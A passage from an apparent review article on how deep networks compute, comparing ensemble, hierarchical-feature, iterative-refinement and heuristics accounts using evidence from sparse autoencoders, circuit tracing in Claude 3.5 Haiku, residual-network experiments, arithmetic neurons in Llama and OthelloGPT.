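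Superposition causes little interference as long as few features are active at once, as an example with two neurons shows. Three features can be represented by the directions a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, a later neuron multiplies the two activations by the matching components of that feature's direction, adds the products and applies ReLU. If only a is present, the readings before ReLU are 1 for a and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the network recovers a perfectly. If a and b are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and a and b each read as 0.5, half their true strength. If all three are present, they cancel and all three readings are zero.

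A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo it. This is a second, simpler network, which researchers train on the activations x of the network they are studying. It first computes a long list of numbers,

f = ReLU(Wx + b),

and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

x̂ = Df + c.

Each column of D is one entry in a learned dictionary, a direction of length 1 that stands for a possible feature, and fᵢ is the strength with which entry i is present. The dictionary has many more entries than x has numbers. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

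‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity in the list, which pushes most of its numbers to zero. Increasing λ reduces the number of active entries, which makes the description easier to read but less accurate. Researchers hope that the directions that rebuild the activations accurately with few active entries are the ones the network itself uses.

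The formula doesn't guarantee this. In the example with two neurons, describing (0.5, 0.87) as a plus b incurs a penalty of 2λ. If a and b often occur together, a dictionary with a single entry for the combination would reduce the penalty to λ, even though the network stores the two separately. Autoencoders that reconstruct equally well can therefore produce different sets of features. The objective also rewards reconstructing a layer's activations whether or not later layers use them, so researchers still have to intervene on an entry to find out whether it has a causal effect.

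### Two steps in a language model

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits of dictionary features through language models developed at the AI company Anthropic. It used transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that take an MLP's input and predict its output. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP, whereas a sparse autoencoder only redescribes activations the model has already computed.

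Their transcoder is also cross-layer, so a feature that reads from the residual stream at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ,

where aₖ lists the feature activations at layer k and Dₖ→ℓ holds the directions that those features write to layer ℓ. Training again minimises reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity. As *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains, separate transcoders for each layer would tend to rediscover a persistent feature again and again, and a graph would then show it as several nodes.

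Replacing every MLP with these predictions gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer language model, the largest version had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts the original got wrong and easy prompts, on which it was at least 80% confident.) That match is too poor for explaining individual answers, so for each prompt Ameisen and colleagues fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and, at each layer, add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt only because the researchers have added the errors back, so the match doesn't show whether the features are right.

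With these values fixed, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. The researchers remove the weak arrows and group similar features by hand.

The best-known example comes from the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, the token "Dallas" activates features for Texas, while "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. Together, the two groups raise the score of "Austin". The model appears to work out the state first and then its capital, although "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

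To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California in their place. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce. The Texas features therefore meet both demands of the hierarchical account, at least on this prompt. The model computes them from an earlier feature, and changing them changes the output as the account predicts.

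The graph also contains a direct arrow from Dallas to "Austin", which skips Texas. The model adds this shortcut's contribution to that of the two-step route, so even the standard example of a hierarchy is to a small extent an ensemble. Ameisen and colleagues found a more parallel arrangement when the 18-layer model completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". One route started from the words "plays" and "sport" and favoured sports in general, and another started from Jordan's name and favoured basketball. Suppressing the features on either route strongly affected the answer but affected the other route's features much less.

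Some of the method's limits bear on the question of hierarchy. The graphs show what information attention moves between words but not why, so they can miss steps. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, still had a reconstruction error of about 22%. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the effects of changing activations in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical). The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer, so graphs of longer chains of steps are less reliable without a direct intervention to check them.

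Cross-layer features also make a computation look shallower. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. Paths in the cross-layer graphs averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders. If the original model strengthens the feature layer by layer, the shorter graph misdescribes it. Counting the steps in a graph is therefore a poor way to measure how deep a model's computation is.

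Other groups have since taken up the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software for producing the graphs on models with public weights, and Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive version, has published replications and extensions by researchers from several organisations. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports a transcoder with 59% token accuracy, close to the original result. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses the attention gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of features and adding them to the graphs. This work makes the method more complete and easier to check, but it doesn't show that clear two-step circuits are typical of what large models do.

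### What depth makes possible

Some computations need intermediate features. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. Suppose a feature should fire whenever two digits add up to 5, and that it takes its input directly from features for the individual digits. Its input is a sum of one contribution from each digit, so

input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4).

For the feature to fire on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left must be positive (taking the firing threshold as zero). At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature also wrongly fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs a layer in between. The researchers found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with "lookup table" features that fire on particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9.

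One intermediate layer is a modest requirement. A standard construction, which Matus Telgarsky used to prove that depth can matter far more, starts from the function

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5).

Between 0 and 1, the graph of t is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying t to its own output gives two tents side by side, and each further application doubles the number of tents. Ten applications take ten layers of two neurons each and produce a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU neuron can add at most one bend to the graph. The zigzag has 1,023 bends, so a network with one hidden layer needs at least 1,023 neurons to produce it, while the ten-layer network uses 20.

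Few practical tasks resemble a zigzag. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) cites a more relevant theorem by Poggio and colleagues, which shows that deep networks can represent hierarchically structured functions with far fewer parameters than shallow ones. But such theorems establish only that suitable weights exist. Training may never find them, just as it missed a good solution for the plain 34-layer network of He and colleagues.

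### Does training find the hierarchy?

To study learning, Cagnetta and colleagues invented a task whose hierarchy they control, the Random Hierarchy Model. Each class label generates a group of s high-level features, chosen at random from m equivalent groups. Each of those features generates a group of s lower-level features in the same way, and so on for L levels. The network receives only the bottom level, a string of d = sᴸ symbols, and has to recover the class. They call equivalent groups synonyms because exchanging one for another never changes the class.

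With 8 classes, 8 synonyms, groups of 2 and 3 levels, each input has 8 symbols and there are 8⁸ possible inputs, almost 17 million. Networks with one hidden layer, which the researchers tested on two-level versions of the task, needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs. Convolutional networks with one more layer than the task has levels needed only about

P* = n꜀ × mᴸ

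examples, where n꜀ is the number of classes. In this case that is 8 × 8³ = 4,096.

The deep networks also solved the task in the way the hierarchical account describes. Cagnetta and colleagues exchanged synonyms in the input and measured how much the activations in each layer changed. After enough training, exchanges at the lowest level of the hierarchy stopped affecting activations from the second layer onwards, and exchanges at the next level stopped affecting them from the third. Each layer had learned to treat synonyms at one more level as equivalent. This invariance required about the same amount of training data as good performance on new inputs.

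The formula for P* follows from how a network can discover synonyms. Because the rules are random, a given group of symbols is a little more common in some classes than in others, and its synonyms vary across classes in the same way. If v is the number of different symbols at each level, the typical size of these differences, relative to the average frequency, is √(mv/mᴸ). A network trained on P examples can only estimate the frequencies, with a relative sampling error of about √(n꜀mv/P). It can detect the differences once this error is no larger than they are, and setting the two expressions equal gives P = n꜀mᴸ.

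A hierarchy in the data and enough layers to represent it are therefore not sufficient for learning. The lower-level features must also reveal something about the answer on their own, so that training has something to start from, and the theorems about representation don't cover this condition. Cagnetta and colleagues removed this information by constructing a version of the task in which every group of symbols is equally common in every class. The data were still hierarchical and the networks still had the right number of layers, but the networks' error stayed close to that of random guessing, even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible inputs. The networks also needed exponentially many examples on the original task when the researchers trained them in the "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move and the network learns no new features.

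Real images may well provide such clues, since a wheel on its own makes a car more likely. Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that if CIFAR-10 had three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, learning it would take roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But they chose values that seemed reasonable, so the agreement is only suggestive.

### Classifying images from small patches

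If a wheel is good evidence of a car, a network might add up the evidence from wheels, windows and headlights without checking how they fit together, which could make much of the hierarchy unnecessary. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that can classify images only in this way.

BagNets are modified versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network. Most layers in a BagNet process only one position at a time, so each feature depends on at most a small square patch of the image. The network scores each patch separately for all 1,000 classes and averages the scores, so the positions of the patches don't affect the answer. For example, a picture of five loose wheels could score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle, because more of its patches would show wheels.

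A BagNet with 17 × 17 pixel patches included the correct class among its top five guesses for 80.5% of 224 × 224 pixel images. This matches AlexNet, the network whose 2012 results made deep learning popular. Accuracy rose to 87.6% with 33 × 33 pixel patches, each about 2% of the image. VGG-16, a plain network that sees the whole image, reached 90.1%.

High accuracy on ImageNet is therefore no evidence that a network assembles whole objects from their parts. Some ordinary networks also seem to rely heavily on local evidence. VGG-16's class scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet. VGG-16 also kept 79.4% accuracy on images that Brendel and Bethge had scrambled into textures, many of which people find hard to recognise.

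They also masked several parts of an image, first one at a time and then all together. In a BagNet, the drops in the class score from masking distant parts separately add up exactly to the drop from masking them together. This was nearly true in VGG-16 for parts more than 30 pixels apart. It was less true in deeper and more accurate networks, so those networks combine evidence from distant parts in ways that a sum can't capture.

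A BagNet can still contain a substantial feature hierarchy, because it averages only across patches. Within each patch it applies dozens of layers, which may well build complex features out of simple ones. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 also respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Such a curve bends by only about two pixels across a 33-pixel patch, so a BagNet could hardly distinguish it from a straight line. Networks that process the whole image evidently learn some larger features, even though these barely improve benchmark accuracy. Image classifiers plausibly build hierarchies up to the scale of object parts and then, to varying degrees, classify by adding up the evidence from those parts.

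### Are features the whole story?

The hierarchical account is often combined with the much stronger claim that everything a network computes passes through features, each with a meaning that a person could state without looking at the rest of the network. If so, a long enough list of features would fully describe the network. The circuits in InceptionV1 and the Texas features show that some features of this kind exist, but that is far from showing that networks compute with nothing else.

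Critics of the strong version point out that a network can have an ability without having a feature for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add two-digit numbers, and Ameisen and colleagues found features for the numbers themselves, for pairs of final digits and for the approximate size of the sum. They describe no feature for the rule of addition. The ability lies in how the features connect, so someone who read only a list of what each feature responds to could miss it. A feature's meaning can also depend on context. In the Michael Jordan example, the group of features that pointed towards basketball included one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. A label based on that feature's strongest responses would not have described its role on that prompt.

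The best reply is that the hierarchical account doesn't need the strong version. Circuits consist of weights as well as features, and Ameisen and colleagues worked out how the model adds by tracing the connections. The account can explain a given behaviour if the network computes some intermediate features from earlier ones and interventions on them have the predicted effects, whatever form the rest of the computation takes.

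On this reply, researchers should not expect a complete list of features, and the measurements so far suggest that this is right. If larger dictionaries were getting closer to the network's true features, the replacement model should respond to interventions more like the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately, but that the responses to interventions matched slightly less well. Confirming a feature by intervention gives researchers good reason to think that the network uses it, but if they look for a feature and don't find it, the network may still be doing the computation in a form that the dictionary doesn't capture.

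## Iterative refinement and collections of heuristics

Veit and colleagues' deletion experiments count against a strict hierarchy, but an ensemble isn't the only alternative. A network could form a rough answer early and use its remaining layers to correct it. It could also rely on many narrow rules, each applying to only some inputs. Both descriptions overlap with the ensemble and hierarchical accounts, so evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

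### Correcting one estimate

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, argue that the blocks of a residual network work in stages. A stage is a run of successive blocks whose activations have the same dimensions. The first block in a stage roughly estimates a set of features, and the later blocks refine the estimate without changing what each number stands for. New features appear only between stages, where the dimensions change. In this form of the iterative-refinement account, a 50-layer residual network is still a hierarchy, but with four levels rather than dozens.

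Greff and colleagues turn "without changing what each number stands for" into an equation. If aᵏ is the activation of a unit after block k, and A is the value that the unit is converging on, then

E[aᵏ − A] = 0,

where E is the average over all inputs. An early estimate may be badly wrong for a particular image, but it must not be too high or too low on average. Since this has to hold for every block in the stage, each block's correction must also average zero.

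They tested this by running 5,000 ImageNet photographs through a 50-layer residual network. In the first three stages the average error was close to zero, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the fourth stage the estimates were too low on average.

This is a fairly weak test. Suppose a number represents wheels after one block and windows after the next, and both are equally strong on average. The average difference is then zero, even though the feature has changed completely. The shrinking spread isn't conclusive either. If A is the value at the end of the stage, blocks that each added an unrelated random amount would also make the spread shrink, because fewer additions remain after each block.

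Pictures of what a unit responds to are more direct evidence. Greff and colleagues reproduce some by Chu, Yang and Tadinada, who followed a single unit through three successive blocks. After the first block, the nine image patches that activated it most were three light sources and six bright reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine were reflections. The unit still responded to roughly the same thing but more selectively, as expected under iterative refinement.

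### Why deleting a block does little harm

A toy example shows how a refining network would respond to Veit and colleagues' experiments. Suppose the correct value is 10 and each block moves the current estimate y halfway towards it:

f(y) = 0.5 × (10 − y).

Starting from 0, four blocks give 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375. Deleting any one block lowers the final estimate to 8.75, and deleting any two lowers it to 7.5, so the error rises smoothly with the number of deletions. Swapping blocks doesn't change the result, and wouldn't even if the blocks moved the estimate by different fractions, because each block multiplies the remaining error by a fixed factor and the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

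The blocks in this example all correct a single estimate, and each correction depends on the estimate's current value, so they don't form an ensemble. If the first block is missing, the second makes a correction of 5 instead of 2.5. The ensemble and iterative refinement accounts therefore both predict mild damage from deleting and swapping blocks, so such experiments can't establish an ensemble by themselves.

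The refinement account also helps explain where the damage was greatest. The blocks that reduce the image's resolution mark the boundaries between stages, so removing one deprives the next stage of the features it refines. In VGG every layer replaces its input, which is why deleting any one of them made the network fail. Greff and colleagues accept that a network could come to depend on a particular order of refinements, so that shuffling would do some harm even within a stage.

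The two accounts overlap in highway networks, which slightly predate residual networks and learn how much of each old value to keep and how much to replace. Greff and colleagues derive the highway formula by finding the best weighted average of an old estimate and a new one. If the two estimates have independent errors with variances 1 and 4, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the error variance falls from 1 to 0.8. Such a layer reduces error by averaging, as an ensemble does, but it averages in sequence.

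### Steps that reduce the error

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, worked out which direction a correction should take. Let h be the running total partway through the network and L(h) the error that results from it. If a block adds a small amount F(h), then

L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∂L/∂h.

The last factor is the gradient of the error with respect to the activations, which points in the direction that increases the error fastest. Its product with F(h) is negative when the block moves the activations in a broadly opposite direction. Training reduces the error, so it encourages each block to move the activations in a direction that lowers the error.

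They measured the cosine between each block's output and this gradient in four kinds of residual network. A cosine of −1 would mean that the output points directly against the gradient, and 0 would mean that it is at right angles to it. The cosine was negative for every block and more negative for later ones, but it was only about −0.1 in the last block of a 110-layer network. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the size of the space here, would typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so −0.1 is unlikely to be chance. But it means that only about 1% of the squared length of the update lies along the gradient, and the measurement doesn't show what the rest is for.

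A negative cosine isn't evidence for refinement over an ensemble, either. By the approximation above, any small addition that reduces the error has a negative cosine, including a useful ensemble member's contribution. Jastrzębski and colleagues themselves compare residual blocks to gradient boosting, which builds an ensemble by training each new member to correct the errors of the earlier members' sum.

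The differences Jastrzębski and colleagues found between early and late blocks are more informative. In two of the architectures, which have only one convolutional layer outside the residual blocks, the first few blocks changed the activations by up to twice their original size. Removing the first block ruined the network's performance, while removing most of the later ones had little effect. The researchers conclude that early blocks build new representations and later blocks refine them. The contrast was milder in the standard 110-layer network, where the extra layers between stages seem to build most of the new representations.

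The late blocks mainly decide borderline cases. Many of the images that a block corrected were ones where a shift of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. When the researchers applied the last block of the 110-layer network 20 more times, scaling down its output to stop the activations from exploding, accuracy on borderline test images rose from 43% to 53%. But there were only about 51 such images, so the gain was roughly five images. The loss on the whole test set also went up.

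If the later blocks all made the same kind of correction, they should be able to share one set of weights. Simply sharing them worked badly. With separate normalisation for each use of the shared block, a 110-layer network had a test error of 6.62%. An ordinary network of the same depth, with three times as many weights, had an error of 6.13%, and an ordinary 38-layer network with about as many weights as the shared one had an error of 6.99%. Repeating a block apparently reduces error for a given number of weights, but the blocks of an ordinary network aren't just copies of one another.

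### Layers as time steps

If each layer makes a small change, one can think of depth as time. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, describe this version of refinement for a network with ℓ layers. They let s run from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last, so that each layer takes a step of Δs = 1/ℓ:

h(s + Δs) = h(s) + f(s)Δs.

Here h is the state of the network, and f is the rate at which it changes. The equation is Euler's method, a standard way to follow a smooth curve with short straight steps. In this picture, extra layers shorten the steps rather than add levels of abstraction, so the network follows the curve more closely.

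For example, let f(s) = 2s and h(0) = 0. The exact curve ends at 1. Four layers use the rates 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, each for a quarter of the time, and reach 0.75. Ten layers reach 0.9, and a hundred reach 0.99.

Deleting a layer removes one step, so in a network twice as deep it does about half as much damage. Swapping two neighbouring layers matters even less. If f₁ and f₂ are the layers' rates of change and f₁′ and f₂′ describe how those rates respond to changes in the state, the swap alters the result by only about

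(f₂′f₁ − f₁′f₂)Δs²,

because all that changes is how each layer responds to what the other has added. Doubling the depth cuts this to a quarter.

The updates' directions can distinguish this process from an ensemble. On a smooth path, the rate of change hardly varies between steps, so neighbouring layers should add nearly parallel vectors. In an ensemble, as Liu and colleagues define it, each layer approximates the whole transformation with its own error and contributes a fraction 1/ℓ of the result. If those errors are large and independent, neighbouring updates should point in largely unrelated directions. Error should also fall more with each doubling of depth in a well-trained network on a smooth path than in one that averages.

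However, unrelated updates would not rule out refinement in Greff and colleagues' sense, because an estimate can converge without moving smoothly. If each block in the toy example overshot, with f(y) = 1.5 × (10 − y), the first three corrections would be 15, −7.5 and 3.75. Each correction reverses the direction of the last, but the estimate still converges to 10.

### Rules that cover some inputs

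According to the heuristics account, a network's competence comes from many heuristics, narrow rules that each cover some inputs and together produce the answer. For example, a language model might contain a heuristic that raises the score of "basketball" whenever the text mentions Michael Jordan.

Heuristics differ from the members of an ensemble, which each attempt the whole task. Every tree in a random forest classifies every loan applicant, but a heuristic does nothing on most inputs, and when it does apply, it may only narrow down the answer. Heuristics also differ from features, which are variables, such as the presence of a wheel. A heuristic is a rule that takes features as its condition and changes other features or the output. For example, the car neuron in InceptionV1 applies a rule (windows above wheels) to compute a feature (car).

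Arithmetic is a hard case for the account because a network could instead have learned a short, exact procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". The prompts used numbers from 0 to 300, each of which the models treat as a single token.

They used activation patching to find the parts of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. To check this circuit, they replaced the activations outside it with their averages over many arithmetic prompts. The score of the correct answer was 0.96, on a scale where 0 is the model with every component averaged and 1 is the intact model. About 200 neurons in each of the 16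 later layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough for a similarly good result.

Nikankin and colleagues then plotted the activation of these neurons for every pair of numbers, and many showed a simple pattern. Some fire when a number or the result is in a certain range, for example when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Some respond to remainders, for example when the result is divisible by 8, and others to particular digits. Other neurons fire when both numbers are equal, and in subtraction these raise the score of 0. In division, some neurons raise the scores of a small set of unrelated answers.

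None of these rules can solve 226 − 68 alone, but a few together can. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another adds a point to every number ending in 8, and another to every number with 5 as its tens digit. (The range comes from a real neuron, while the other two rules and the points are invented.) The first rule leaves 31 candidates. Numbers like 168 and 153 score two points, as does 58, which is outside the range but satisfies both digit rules. Only 158 scores three. Each rule contributes different information about the answer, so it would be wrong to describe this process as averaging noisy attempts at it.

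The rules also depend on earlier features. A neuron can't fire for results between 150 and 180 without combining information about both numbers. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the first MLP that respond to numbers above 100, to numbers ending in 8, and to numbers near 17 or 170, and they suggest that later neurons build on these. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar division among the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arithmetic in these models therefore looks like a short hierarchy whose last stage adds up many partial results.

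### How much the arithmetic rules explain

An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one kind of rule. This figure depends on the catalogue of rules, which the researchers wrote themselves. The catalogue is large, with 83 possible remainder rules for each number and another 83 for the result. But a neuron matched a rule only if the rule covered at least 60% of the prompts that the neuron responded to most. For "divisible by 8", the share would be about 12.5% for a neuron with no pattern.

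Nikankin and colleagues also tested the rules by ablation. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell less on average. Accuracy on the covered prompts didn't fall further, partly because other rules also supported the right answer and partly because some neurons fail to fire on prompts that their rule covers.

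In a second experiment, the researchers used their labels to pick out the neurons that should matter for each prompt. Switching those off hurt performance far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated labels. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 of the selected neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This held at every stage of training they checked, so the rules don't seem to have replaced a different, earlier mechanism.

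These are good results because the labels predict which neurons matter for which sums, but they don't cover everything the models do. The ablations used only prompts that the model had answered correctly, and Pythia-6.9B gets only 4% of subtractions right. Nikankin and colleagues also note that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently, because the usual written method handles each digit separately.

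### Local rules behind a model of the board

OthelloGPT is a small transformer that researchers trained on random games of Othello. On each turn, a player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's own discs, then flips the trapped discs. The network receives only a list of moves, such as "C3, C4, D5", and has to predict which moves are legal next.

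The network appears to do this with a model of the board. A linear probe on the network's activations can identify whether each square is empty, belongs to the player whose turn it is, or belongs to the opponent. If researchers edit the activations so that the probe's output changes to a different board, the network predicts moves that are legal on that board. This is a two-step hierarchy, from moves to board and from board to legal moves.

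Researchers studying how the network computes the board state found many local rules. One neuron in the second layer fires if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". The rule applies only at that place on the board. It is unreliable because it ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so later layers have to correct its mistakes. The network's estimate for a square often rises and falls several times over the first five layers, as expected if many imperfect rules were pushing it in different directions.

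In the second step, some neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers detect about 75% of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Each neuron has a small influence. Ablating one in the middle-to-late layers lowered the probability of its move by 1.5% on average, while ablating one in the final layer raised it by 15%, so final-layer neurons seem to suppress moves.

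The researchers' best guess is that OthelloGPT uses a collection of independent heuristics, but they couldn't rule out that it has also learned a compact algorithm. It's not obvious what that algorithm would look like in this network. Replaying a game move by move can take 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers, so it has to do many checks in parallel. A short program that tested every square for legal moves at once would also look like hundreds of unrelated local checks to someone who couldn't see the source code. The distinction depends on whether one brief description generates all the checks. "Heuristics" is the better word if each region of the board has its own version of the A4 rule, but "algorithm" may be better if other neurons apply the rule in the same form all over the board.

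### Can the heuristics account be wrong?

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from 2024, extends the account to neural networks in general. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. Each layer contains several heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. The author proposes treating heuristics, rather than features, as the basic unit of interpretability, and guesses that between 1,000 and 1,000,000 of them might explain a single run of a network. The author is fairly confident that models will keep getting more powerful mainly by learning more heuristics and ways to combine them, but less confident that this is enough to reach artificial general intelligence.

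Because heuristics can feed into one another, this version of the account can explain most of what the hierarchical one explains. The post gives the example of a rule that strengthens a "dog" feature when features for dog ears and a dog snout are present. This version can also accommodate findings that seem to contradict it. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess network Leela represents future optimal moves internally, and that its output depends on them in some positions. The post's author is unsure whether this is general look-ahead or a set of memorised multi-move patterns, but thinks heuristics could describe either.

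The author admits that this flexibility is the theory's biggest weakness, since almost any computation can be broken down into heuristics if the collection can be infinitely large. For example, there are 301 × 301 = 90,601 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 300, so 90,601 rules that each give the sum of one pair would match the output of any adding machine on these numbers, however it worked. The author suggests that the claim becomes more falsifiable if people must be able to understand the heuristics, but that isn't enough, because each of the 90,601 rules is easy to understand.

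A limit on the number of rules, if set before counting, can distinguish a collection of heuristics from both memorisation and a proper algorithm. The full table of sums has about 28 times as many entries as the 3,200 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified for addition in Llama3-8B, so the model is evidently not just looking up sums. But written addition is far more compact, needing only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying.

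A set of rules should also work on inputs that weren't used to find it. Nikankin and colleagues labelled neurons using their activations on the whole grid of numbers up to 300, so their ablations don't test this. A stricter test would derive the rules from part of the grid, use only those rules to predict the model's answers on the rest, and compare the predictions with the model's actual answers, including its mistakes.

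The account should be most useful for explaining mistakes, because a collection of narrow rules ought to fail in places where an algorithm would not. So far it has done little of this. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected to find fewer relevant neurons for the wrong sums, but found more. The neurons did give the correct answer slightly less total support in those cases, but the researchers measured this after they knew which sums had failed. For OthelloGPT, the obvious next step is to use the known rules to find rare positions that those rules handle badly, and then check whether the network's illegal moves (about one in 10,000 predictions) occur there.

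## Which account fits language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and small networks. Researchers have since run similar experiments on language models, and five kinds of measurement help distinguish three of the accounts. In the table, loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next.

| Measurement | Ensemble account | Hierarchical-feature account | Iterative-refinement account |
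|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one layer | Slight damage for most layers | Loss of the abilities that depend on that layer's features | Slight damage, which later layers partly correct |
| Harder problems | No shift towards later layers | Later layers matter more | The estimate may settle later, but no new features appear |
| Matching the layers of a shallow and a deep model | Layers at the same fraction of total depth match | Layers with the same number match, and the deep model's extra layers match nothing | Layers at the same fraction of total depth match |
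| Direction of successive updates | Largely unrelated, if each layer's errors are large and independent | No definite prediction | Nearly parallel, if the path is smooth |
| Loss against depth | Avoidable loss proportional to 1/depth, if errors are independent | Depends on the structure of the data | Avoidable loss proportional to 1/depth³, for a smooth path after full training |

Deleting layers, matching layers and testing on harder problems can give evidence for or against a hierarchy, but they barely distinguish an ensemble from refinement. The direction of the updates and the fall in loss with depth are more useful for distinguishing those two. The heuristics account has no column because it is flexible enough to fit almost any of these results.

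### Deleting and swapping layers

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeats Veit and colleagues' deletion experiment, this time on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models with public weights. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy without further training, and those with more layers were more robust. Deleting or moving the first layer severely damaged performance in every model, and moving the last layer did the same in Pythia. GPT-2 was generally more robust than Pythia, perhaps because it was trained with dropout, although its layers also contain fewer parameters, so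 deleting one removes less.

Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Both the ensemble and refinement accounts predict this, because a swap keeps both layers' contributions. As in image networks, the results are evidence against a strict hierarchy with one level per layer, but not against a looser one in which several layers share each level.

### Reading predictions from the middle layers

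To find out what the layers are doing, researchers often use a technique called the logit lens. It takes the transformer's last step, which normally scores the possible next tokens from the final vector, and applies it to the residual stream after an earlier layer:

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ)).

Here hₗ is the residual stream after layer l, norm is the model's final normalisation, W is the matrix that produces the scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if all later layers added nothing. If the result is nonsense, the layer may contain no useful information, or the information may be in a form that norm and W can't decode. The tuned lens tries to fix the second problem by training a small correction for each layer.

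Using the logit lens and other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose that language models work in four overlapping stages. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the layers from there to about the middle build features. The logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction in these two stages. Then "prediction neurons", which raise the scores of particular tokens, become more common, and the intermediate prediction starts to approach the final one. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber the prediction neurons.

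They call the third stage "prediction ensembling". To test this, they trained probes on 32 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "ing". Probes on groups of neurons beat every probe on a single neuron. But that would also happen if the neurons followed different narrow rules, as in the arithmetic circuits, so it isn't evidence of averaging in particular. Even if the third stage is an ensemble, it uses features that the second stage built.

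In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) provide causal evidence that the order of the stages matters. They gave models two tasks: answering multiple-choice questions with options A to D, and labelling the sentiment of a text as positive or negative. They then copied an activation from the sentiment task into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it after roughly the middle of the network. Later layers evidently couldn't redo the earlier layers' work of finding the permitted answers, which they should be able to do if layers were interchangeable members of an ensemble.

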